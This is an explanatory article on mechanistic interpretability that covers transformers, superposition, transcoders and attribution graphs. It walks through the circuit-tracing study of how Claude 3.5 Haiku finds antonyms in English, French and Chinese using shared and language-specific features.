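# Shared and language-specific circuits in production language models, as seen by circuit tracing

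## What features and circuits are, and how a model might handle many languages

A large language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Suppose the text asks for the opposite of "small" and ends with an opening quotation mark. A competent model supplies "large". If the question is in French, about "petit", it supplies "grand", and if it is in Chinese, about 小, it supplies 大. These answers alone don't show how the model produced them. It might store a separate set of antonyms for each language. It might store only English antonyms, translating the question into English and the answer back. Or it might work with meanings that aren't tied to any particular language.

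In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They work in mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to describe a neural network's computations in terms people can follow.

### Inside a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Before a transformer processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training, and their choices can be odd. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, describes a tokeniser that represents an acronym as a "Caps Lock" token followed by lower-case letters.

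Tokenisers also split words into pieces more often in some languages than in others. For *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) compiled lists of common words to test Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They chose only Chinese words that were single tokens, but just 55% of the French words, 43% of the German words and 13% of the Russian words in their lists were single tokens. A model that receives a word in pieces has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) observed this in their own small models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Their tokeniser was balanced across five languages but still often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the layers up to layer 3 worked mainly on reassembling them.

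Each token enters the model as a vector, a fixed list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $j$, then

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right),$$

where $f_j$ is the computation in layer $j$. It depends on the current position and the earlier ones, never on later ones. The largest Llama-2 model has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: a layer "reads" from the stream, "writes" by adding to it, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So a layer near the end can use something that a layer near the start put in.

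A layer has two parts. In the attention part, several attention heads work in parallel, and each copies information from some token positions to others. Elhage and colleagues analyze separately which positions a head copies from and what information it copies. In the antonym question, the word "small" appears several tokens before the gap, so at least one head has to copy information about it to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

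The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the result through a simple non-linear function, and adds a multiple of its output vector back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position and compares it with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the logit $z_t$ of token $t$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

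$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

If the logit of "large" is 2 higher than that of "grand", "large" is about 7.4 times as probable. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, researchers can measure how much a single component directly raises or lowers the logit of a given word.

### From neurons to features

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A list of the neurons active on the word "petit" would therefore do little to help someone find the concept of smallness. A few neurons come close to standing for one thing. Wendler and colleagues cite earlier work on small models that found single neurons for French and for German.

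The usual explanation is superposition. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) formulates the hypothesis, a model represents $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $m$ much larger than $d$. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity, rarely active, that often stands for a recognisable concept. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so the features have to overlap. Write the activity as $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$, with $v_i$ the direction of feature $i$ (of length 1) and $a_i$ its strength. Measuring feature $j$ along its own direction gives

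$$v_j \cdot x = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The last term is interference from everything else that is active at the same moment.

Three features can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the other two have measured values of −0.5, and a non-linear function that sets negative values to zero removes this error. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each has a measured value of only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as features are seldom active together. This holds for most concepts, since few sentences concern, for example, both antonyms and journal volume numbers.

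Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Its best-known support comes from tiny networks built to show it, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). *Toy Models* describes superposition and the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons as likely to carry over to real networks, and the exact geometry as much less certain.

If concepts are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on recorded activity from the first. In a common form it computes

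$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $a$ has many more entries than $x$. Training pushes down the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ together with a penalty on the activity in $a$. The autoencoder must thus rebuild the original activity from a handful of active entries, and each entry becomes a candidate feature. Researchers then collect the passages of text on which an entry is most active and give it a label. If the passages mention small things in English, French and Chinese, the feature is language-agnostic. If they are all French, it is language-specific. Some features have a label like "say large", because what they mainly do is raise the logits of certain words.

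The rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly, so the features leave out some of what the model does. Researchers also use the word "feature" for both a direction that the model supposedly uses and an entry in a tool that they trained, and the two may not match. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. For the antonym question, a circuit might connect features for smallness and oppositeness to one that promotes "large". To find circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and drew the connections between its features as an attribution graph.

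### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is a way to look inside a model that takes less compute and needs no second network. The vectors in the residual stream have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can take one from a middle layer, treat it as if it came from the last layer, and compute logits from it. Wendler and colleagues prompted the smallest Llama-2 model for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". The lens gave the correct answer, 花, at the last layer, but it gave "flower" at intermediate layers, even though the prompt contained no English.

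That is consistent with the model translating through English but doesn't establish it, because the lens can express a layer's contents only as tokens. Wendler and colleagues point out that when later layers use information that doesn't bear directly on the next token, the lens either misses it or shows it as noise. If a middle layer held a concept of a flower that belonged to no language but lay slightly closer to the output vector for "flower" than to those for "fleur" and 花, the lens would still print "flower".

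### Three possible designs

In the most straightforward design, a model would have separate features and circuits for each language. French text would activate French features from the first layer to the last. Names and numerals aside, a paragraph and its translation would share hardly more active features than two unrelated paragraphs. An intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal activation by hand, would also affect only one language. For example, switching off the English antonym feature would not change the model's answer in French.

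The amount of training text is evidence against a design with wholly separate machinery for each language. Llama-2's training text was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The German and Chinese text still amounts to 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens, which is plenty for learning vocabulary and grammar. But separate machinery for German would have to learn every fact and skill from the German text alone, and models of this kind do better in their less common languages than one would expect from so little text.

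Translating into English and back would solve the data problem, because the model could use whatever it learned from English in every language. People already translate prompts into English by hand before giving them to a model, which often improves the result. Wendler and colleagues quote a news report that describes a model doing this internally, a chatbot that "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". If a model worked this way, its middle-layer activity on a French prompt should resemble its activity on the English version, with features for English words, and it should convert the result into French near the end. An English prompt would need no conversion at either stage. A model that had never seen English could not work this way, though it might translate through another dominant language.

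If a model shares concepts across languages but handles input and output separately for each language, its early layers would still differ by language because the tokens differ, and its late layers would differ because the words to be produced differ. In the layers between, "small", "petit" and 小 would activate the same features. The most informative predictions are about interventions. Replacing the "opposite" features in a French prompt with "synonym" features found in an English prompt should make the model produce a French synonym. Replacing only the features that mark the language should change the answer's language but keep its meaning.

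Counting the features that are active across languages can rule out wholly separate machinery for each language, but it can't distinguish shared concepts from translation into English. If a model used English words as a pivot, the features for those words would be active on French and Chinese prompts too, and would look shared. Better evidence comes from cases where English words and concepts don't match one to one. For example, French has "léger" for something that isn't heavy and "clair" for a colour that isn't dark, while English has "light" for both. A model that translated each into the bare English word would have to work out from context whether the opposite was "lourd" or "foncé", whereas a model with shared concepts could have kept the two meanings separate. The connections from the shared features to the output also provide evidence. If they heavily favour English words, the concepts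 are less neutral than the count of shared features suggests.

A model could combine different designs. It could share its concepts and keep its grammar separate, or share more between French and English than between either and Chinese. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a literature divided between an English "pivot language" and shared multilingual structures, but several proposals in that literature combine the two. Wendler and colleagues, for example, conclude that Llama-2 works in concepts that lean towards English. *Getting More from Less* (2024) attributes another hypothesis to Zhao and colleagues, in which the model solves the task in English while drawing on knowledge from many languages, then answers in the language required. The useful questions are therefore which parts a model shares across languages, at which layers, and how far English has a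 special role.

### A production model, since retired

A production model is one that a company offers to customers, rather than one that researchers train to study. Ameisen and colleagues developed their method on a small 18-layer transformer and also used a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as Anthropic's "lightweight production model" at the time of writing and date its release to October 2024. Anthropic announced it on 22 October as the next generation of its fastest model (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024), but the developer Willison recorded its release on 4 November (*Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024).

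According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired the 2024 model on its own platforms on 19 February 2026 and recommended Claude Haiku 4.5 in its place. Haiku 5.5 followed in October 2026. Findings about the 2024 model do not necessarily hold for these successors, and even the input can differ between models given the same text. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the same long prompt takes about 1.25 times as many tokens in Haiku 5.5 as in Haiku 4.5.

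Anthropic has never published Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, the learned numbers that define the model. Outsiders can browse the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues put online, but they cannot trace a new prompt or repeat an intervention.

Most follow-up work therefore uses smaller models with open weights. Harrasse and colleagues, for instance, studied Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and nine models they trained themselves, the larger of which have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. These nine are tiny compared with commercial models, but training them let the researchers choose the training text. They varied the share of English from 90% down to 20%, and trained one model without any English.

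## How an attribution graph is built and tested

Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a network that takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output with only a few features active in between. They use it because a sparse autoencoder identifies features in a model's activity at one point but doesn't explain how the model computed that activity. After replacing the MLP's neurons with the transcoder's features, they calculate how strongly each feature drives later ones and draw the result as a graph for one prompt. They then test the graph by changing features inside the original model.

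### Training the transcoder

In a per-layer transcoder, each feature reads the input of one MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. In the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, each feature also reads at a single layer, but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP there. The encoder computes the feature activations

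$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right).$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder vector of one feature, and its product with $x^{\ell}$ is that feature's preactivation. JumpReLU passes the preactivation on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The decoder then predicts the MLP output as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

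A feature in layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and for each later layer. The prediction for layer 10 is therefore the sum of contributions from the features in layers 1 to 10.

As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity loss. The reconstruction loss is

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2.$$

The sparsity loss is

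$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\left\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\right\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and the researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to its input at first, then levels off at 1. If the quantity in brackets is 3, the tanh is 0.995, and doubling the quantity to 6 adds less than 0.005. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features. The formula includes the length of the decoder vectors because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, without changing the reconstruction.

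A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues aimed to keep the average number of active features per token in the low hundreds, because early trials at that level produced graphs they could interpret.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to many layers, which makes the graphs shorter. For example, the correct completion of "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph for this prompt contained a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. With the cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. However, the original model may use the longer chain, in which case the shorter graph is easier to read but less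 faithful.

Cross-layer transcoders also need more memory than per-layer transcoders. With the same number of features, the number of decoder parameters is larger by a factor of roughly half the model's layer count, so a 40-layer model would need about 20 times as many. Ameisen and colleagues still found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about equally well on others. They add that per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, can still give useful graphs.

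### How well the substitute fits

The researchers build the replacement model by keeping the original's attention heads and replacing its MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions. Errors can then build up from layer to layer. For example, a poor reconstruction in layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, where the transcoder has to process activity unlike its training data.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model and the original had the same most likely next token. The two matched 50% of the time with a transcoder of 10 million features, trained on a small 18-layer research model rather than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled prompts from a public dataset and kept only next tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removed easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often, and tokens that the 18-layer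 model got wrong, on which they might agree less. The 50% is therefore not the rate of agreement on ordinary text.

Ameisen and colleagues report no such percentage for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features across all layers, and the figures Ameisen and colleagues give for a transcoder of that size suggest a looser fit than in the research model.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
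|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens for the transcoder | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average number of active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same most likely next token | 50% | not reported |

Haiku's transcoder has almost twice the relative error, even with more than twice as many active features per token. Its match rate could well be below 50%, but these numbers aren't enough to calculate it, because the amount of error needed to change the top prediction may differ between models.

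### Correcting the substitute for one prompt

A substitute that disagrees with the original on half the harder tokens is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they want to study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and token position,

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell},$$

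and then add this error back as a constant. They also hold two other things at the values they had in that run. One is the attention patterns, the weights with which each head combines information from different positions. The other is the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its scale steady before a layer reads it.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same outputs as the original, because the errors are defined so that $\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$. The match is no evidence that the features are right, since a transcoder with useless features would also match once its larger errors were added back. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and departs from it further away. They have to test separately how closely the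 replacement's response to a change resembles the original's, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness.

### Calculating the edges

The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions has two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.

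The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. No such weight is stored anywhere in the model. The researchers calculate it from the source's decoder vectors, the target's encoder vector and everything that lies between:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

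The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ covers all the routes from the source's token position to the target's, both directly along the residual stream and through one or more attention heads.

An ordinary transformer has no such fixed weight, because the effects of separate inputs don't always add. A ReLU neuron outputs 1 for an input of 1 and 0 for an input of −1. If it receives both inputs together, they cancel and it outputs 0, although the separate outputs sum to 1. Extra activity can also change which words an attention head attends to, or change the denominator in normalisation, which rescales everything else in the residual stream.

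The local replacement model avoids all three problems. Features have taken the place of the MLP neurons. With its pattern fixed, an attention head only multiplies vectors by constant matrices and adds them. With its denominator fixed, normalisation is division by a constant. Between one feature's decoder and another's encoder, nothing remains but multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so the target's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

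$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

In an invented example, the target is a feature that promotes the word "large". A feature for smallness has an activation of 2.0 and a virtual weight of 0.3 to the target, so it contributes 0.6. A feature for French text contributes −0.2 and an error node contributes 0.1. The target's preactivation is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. This exceeds the target's threshold of 0.4, so the target is active, with an activation of 0.5. If the smallness feature had an activation of 1.0, it would contribute 0.3, the total would be 0.2, and the target would be inactive.

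These sums hold only for the prompt being studied, since attention patterns and denominators differ between prompts. Because the patterns are fixed, a graph can show that a head carried information from "small" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "small".

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the part worth reading, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge, then divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node. In the example, the inputs of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1 become shares of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the "large" feature supplied half of the output token's input, the smallness feature's influence through that path would be about 0.33.

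If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The researchers rank nodes by their average influence on the output tokens, weighted by each token's probability. By default they keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues say they picked the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it.

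A completeness score measures the loss from pruning. It is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with pruned nodes counted as errors. Pruning a graph to a tenth of its nodes lowers completeness by about 20%. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

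A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence that traces back to the input tokens rather than to errors. On one prompt whose completion was "telephone", the cross-layer and per-layer graphs for the 18-layer model had nearly the same completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

A replacement model that predicts the original model's output better doesn't necessarily give a better graph. In a review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe further training of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI, to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The gap between the two sets of probabilities, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The 50% match in the 18-layer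 model is likewise a poor guide to the quality of an individual graph.

### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of which play similar roles. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three features drove the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one supernode.

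Each box in the published diagrams is a supernode, a group of features that have something in common that matters for the prompt. The researchers form these groups by looking at the text on which each feature is active, the words it promotes and its connections in the graph. They tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. Some groupings are debatable. In a graph for the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the athlete's name.

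The diagrams also omit parts that the model needs but the researchers consider uninteresting, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Each diagram therefore shows only part of a pruned graph, which describes a substitute model. To limit hindsight bias, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of any intervention.

### Testing the graph on the original model

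A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by intervening on the model. They might weaken the features in one supernode and measure the effect on other supernodes and the answer.

Intervening on cross-layer features is awkward because each feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and that in the original model the activity in layer 2 partly caused the activity in layer 3. If a researcher added the feature's vector at both layers, layer 3 would receive the effect twice, once directly and once through layer 2.

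Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record its MLP outputs. For each layer in a selected range, they then calculate what the MLP output would be if only the activations of the chosen features changed. They fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the model compute the later layers itself, usually with the attention patterns still fixed. This prevents knock-on effects within the range. An alternative, iterative patching, includes these effects by recomputing the features layer by layer, but repeated encoding and decoding can compound errors.

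Constrained patching makes some agreement with the graph automatic. In the invented example, reversing the smallness feature from 2.0 to −2.0 changes its contribution from 0.6 to −0.6 and the target's preactivation from 0.5 to −0.7. If the patched range ends at the layer where the target reads, this drop is guaranteed, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that defined the edge. The drop therefore doesn't show whether the original model uses these features in this way. The real test is whether effects further downstream match the graph. If the graph has feature A driving B, B driving C, and C promoting a word, then weakening A will weaken B almost by construction, but whether C and the word also respond depends on how the original model works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the effect on the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

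Ameisen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59 in this way. In its graph, one set of features computed the sum's last digit and another its approximate size. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit pathway weakened, but the features for a sum of about 92 stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units place. This fits the graph well. However, when they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

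Features from one prompt can also replace those in another. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph has an intermediate step for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

These interventions often push features well outside their normal range. Setting a group of features to zero often changes the answer too little, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. When they insert features from another prompt, they often set them far above their typical activation. In the acronym example, reversing the supernode for "an A in second place" barely changed the prediction, and the effect appeared only at five times that strength. For each supernode, they also chose the final layer of the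 patched range that gave the largest effect. A successful intervention therefore shows that the features can move the answer in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the original answer they explain.

In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on later features with the graph's estimates of influence. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some of this agreement is presumably automatic, since each patch covered the feature's own layer and the next two. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

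### circuit-tracer and the open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced a free library that lets researchers outside the company trace open models. The library initially supported two small models, Google's Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with two of the original researchers as mentors.

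*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library for building and testing attribution graphs. The user supplies a prompt and chooses a model with ready-made transcoders. The library takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability, and traces back from them to the features, errors and input tokens. It then prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where the user can label features, group them into supernodes and choose which ones to change. Interventions use iterative patching by default, but the user can select constrained patching instead, so two people who test the same graph may run different experiments.

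Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, offers the same functions to users who don't program. Hanna and colleagues list Gemma-2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3 4B as the models available there. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their review.

The library doesn't train transcoders, which is the expensive part. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model about 3,844 hours. Most users therefore depend on the transcoders that others have published. In May 2026, PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, on the public index of Python packages, listed transcoders for these models:

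| Model | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | cross-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | per-layer |

Only three of the five entries include the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used on Haiku. A difference between a Haiku graph and, for example, a Qwen graph may therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model. Neuronpedia has since added a separate tool, from the OpenMOSS group, that also traces attention.

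Hanna and colleagues repeated two of Anthropic's experiments on Gemma-2 2B. On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. The researchers then multiplied the Texas features by −4, raised the California features to ten times their original value, and patched layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087.

The other experiment used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph contained separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. Without intervention, the model continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal value throughout, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed to English while the subject remained basketball, as one would expect if the model handles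 meaning and output language separately. But this is one sampled continuation of one prompt, and the experiment used per-layer transcoders.

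## How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds an opposite in English, French and Chinese

In the antonym experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three prompts with the same meaning. Each stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the model's next word should be the answer.

| Language | Prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| English | The opposite of "small" is " | big, or large |
| French | Le contraire de "petit" est " | grand |
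| Chinese | "小"的反义词是" | 大 |

The English completion is "big" in the paper's list of prompts but "large" in its diagrams. Either is correct, and the plots for some later experiments include both.

Apart from punctuation, the prompts have no text in common, and their word order differs. In the Chinese prompt, 小 ("small") comes before 反义词 ("antonym"), while in English and French the word for "opposite" comes first. The vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so it can reflect the request for an opposite at "small" and "petit" but not at 小. A circuit that works for all three prompts therefore has to combine the adjective with that request at a later position. In Haiku, the antonym features are active at the prompt's final token.

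### From the question to the answer

The simplified graph for each language contains six groups of features. Lindsey and colleagues label three of them multilingual: "small", "antonym" and "say large". The other three are specific to that language. In the French graph, one is for "contraire", one is for an opening quotation mark in French text, and one promotes the French word for "large".

On the token "small", "petit" or 小, features in the early layers respond to the word's meaning as a size. The word for "opposite" activates a separate group of features specific to its language, which then activate antonym features in the middle layers. In other texts, the antonym features become active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. The "small" and antonym features together activate "say large" features, which promote words for "large" in more than one language.

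The features for the quotation mark follow a parallel path. As printed, all three prompts end with the same mark, so the model can't identify the language from the mark alone. The features at that position still differ between prompts, so they must draw on the earlier words. In the French graph, they activate "say large in French" together with the shared "say large" features, and "grand" becomes the most likely next word. In English, the last stage is less distinct because the shared features often promote "large" or "big" directly.

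Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a combination of language-invariant and language-equivariant circuits. The invariant part is the same in every language, while the equivariant part changes with the language but keeps its form. For example, the French graph has a group for French quotation marks, and the Chinese graph has a group with the same role for Chinese ones.

The dotted line in the diagrams marks a step that attribution graphs leave out. In this step, the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which words the attention heads attend to.

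### The French graph in more detail

Haiku's tokeniser cuts "contraire" into "contr" and "aire". Neither piece means "opposite" by itself, since "contr" could also begin "contrat" (contract) or "contrôle" (check), and many unrelated French words end in "aire". The model first has to join the pieces, a step Lindsey and colleagues call detokenisation. In the French graph, the joined word then activates abstract features that aren't tied to French.

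"Petit" is a single token, so it doesn't need this step. It activates the multilingual "small" features, which the model can then use at the later position where it has to answer.

The French graph also contains a group called "predict size", which the simpler diagrams omit because its effect is weaker than the others'. Judging by its label, it makes size words more likely without favouring "large" over "small". If so, the model arrives at "grand" partly by narrowing the answer to size words and partly by selecting the right one. This graph is also simplified, but Lindsey and colleagues say its structure is broadly similar to that of the circuits in other languages.

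They divide the computation into an operation, an operand and a language. The terms come from arithmetic, where in 36 + 59 the operation is addition and the operands are the two numbers. Here the operation is "give the antonym" and the operand is "small". If the model really handles these separately, a researcher should be able to change one and leave the others as they were. Lindsey and colleagues tested all three parts. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning. The two changes to the meaning gave these results:

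| | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | large | grand | 大 |
| Synonym features in place of antonym features | little | minuscule | a word for "tiny" |
| "Hot" features in place of "small" features | cold | froid | a word for "cold" |

### Replacing the antonym features with synonym features

To find substitutes for the antonym features, Lindsey and colleagues traced the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*. They found a similar group of synonym features at the same depth in the model. They then suppressed the antonym features in the original English, French and Chinese prompts and switched on the synonym features from the English prompt instead. In each case the model answered with a synonym in the language of the prompt.

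The synonym and antonym features are less opposed than their functions suggest. The inner product between their encoder vectors was positive for every pair, so the two kinds of feature tend to respond to similar activity. This makes sense, since both are relevant when the task is to find a word related to another word. The lowest inner product between their decoder vectors was only slightly negative, so synonym features don't simply write the reverse of what antonym features write. If they did, these products would have been strongly negative, and suppressing the antonym features would have had much the same effect as activating the synonym features.

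In all three languages, the "say large" groups fell to between 0% and 20% of their normal activity. The groups for "small", "opposite" and the quotation mark stayed at 100%, but this is little evidence of anything, because they come before the antonym features in the circuit, and changing a later part of the model can't affect an earlier one.

The new answers needed very strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues set the antonym features to −5 times their normal activation and the synonym features to 6 times their activation on the English synonym prompt. When they varied the strength, the synonym overtook the antonym at about 4 times. They call the strength of these interventions unnatural.

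When the model correctly answers the synonym prompt, the same features are active at their ordinary strength, but the rest of that prompt also calls for a synonym. In the altered run, the prompt still contains "opposite", the features for that word are fully active, and whatever the transcoder failed to capture still favours an antonym. The synonym features may need extra strength to outweigh all this. However, later layers never receive such activity when the model processes normal text, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the model ordinarily finds French or Chinese synonyms through the synonym features.

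The case study doesn't test the effect of inserting unrelated features at 6 times their natural strength, which would have been a useful control. Still, merely disturbing the model seems unlikely to produce a fitting synonym in the right language three times.

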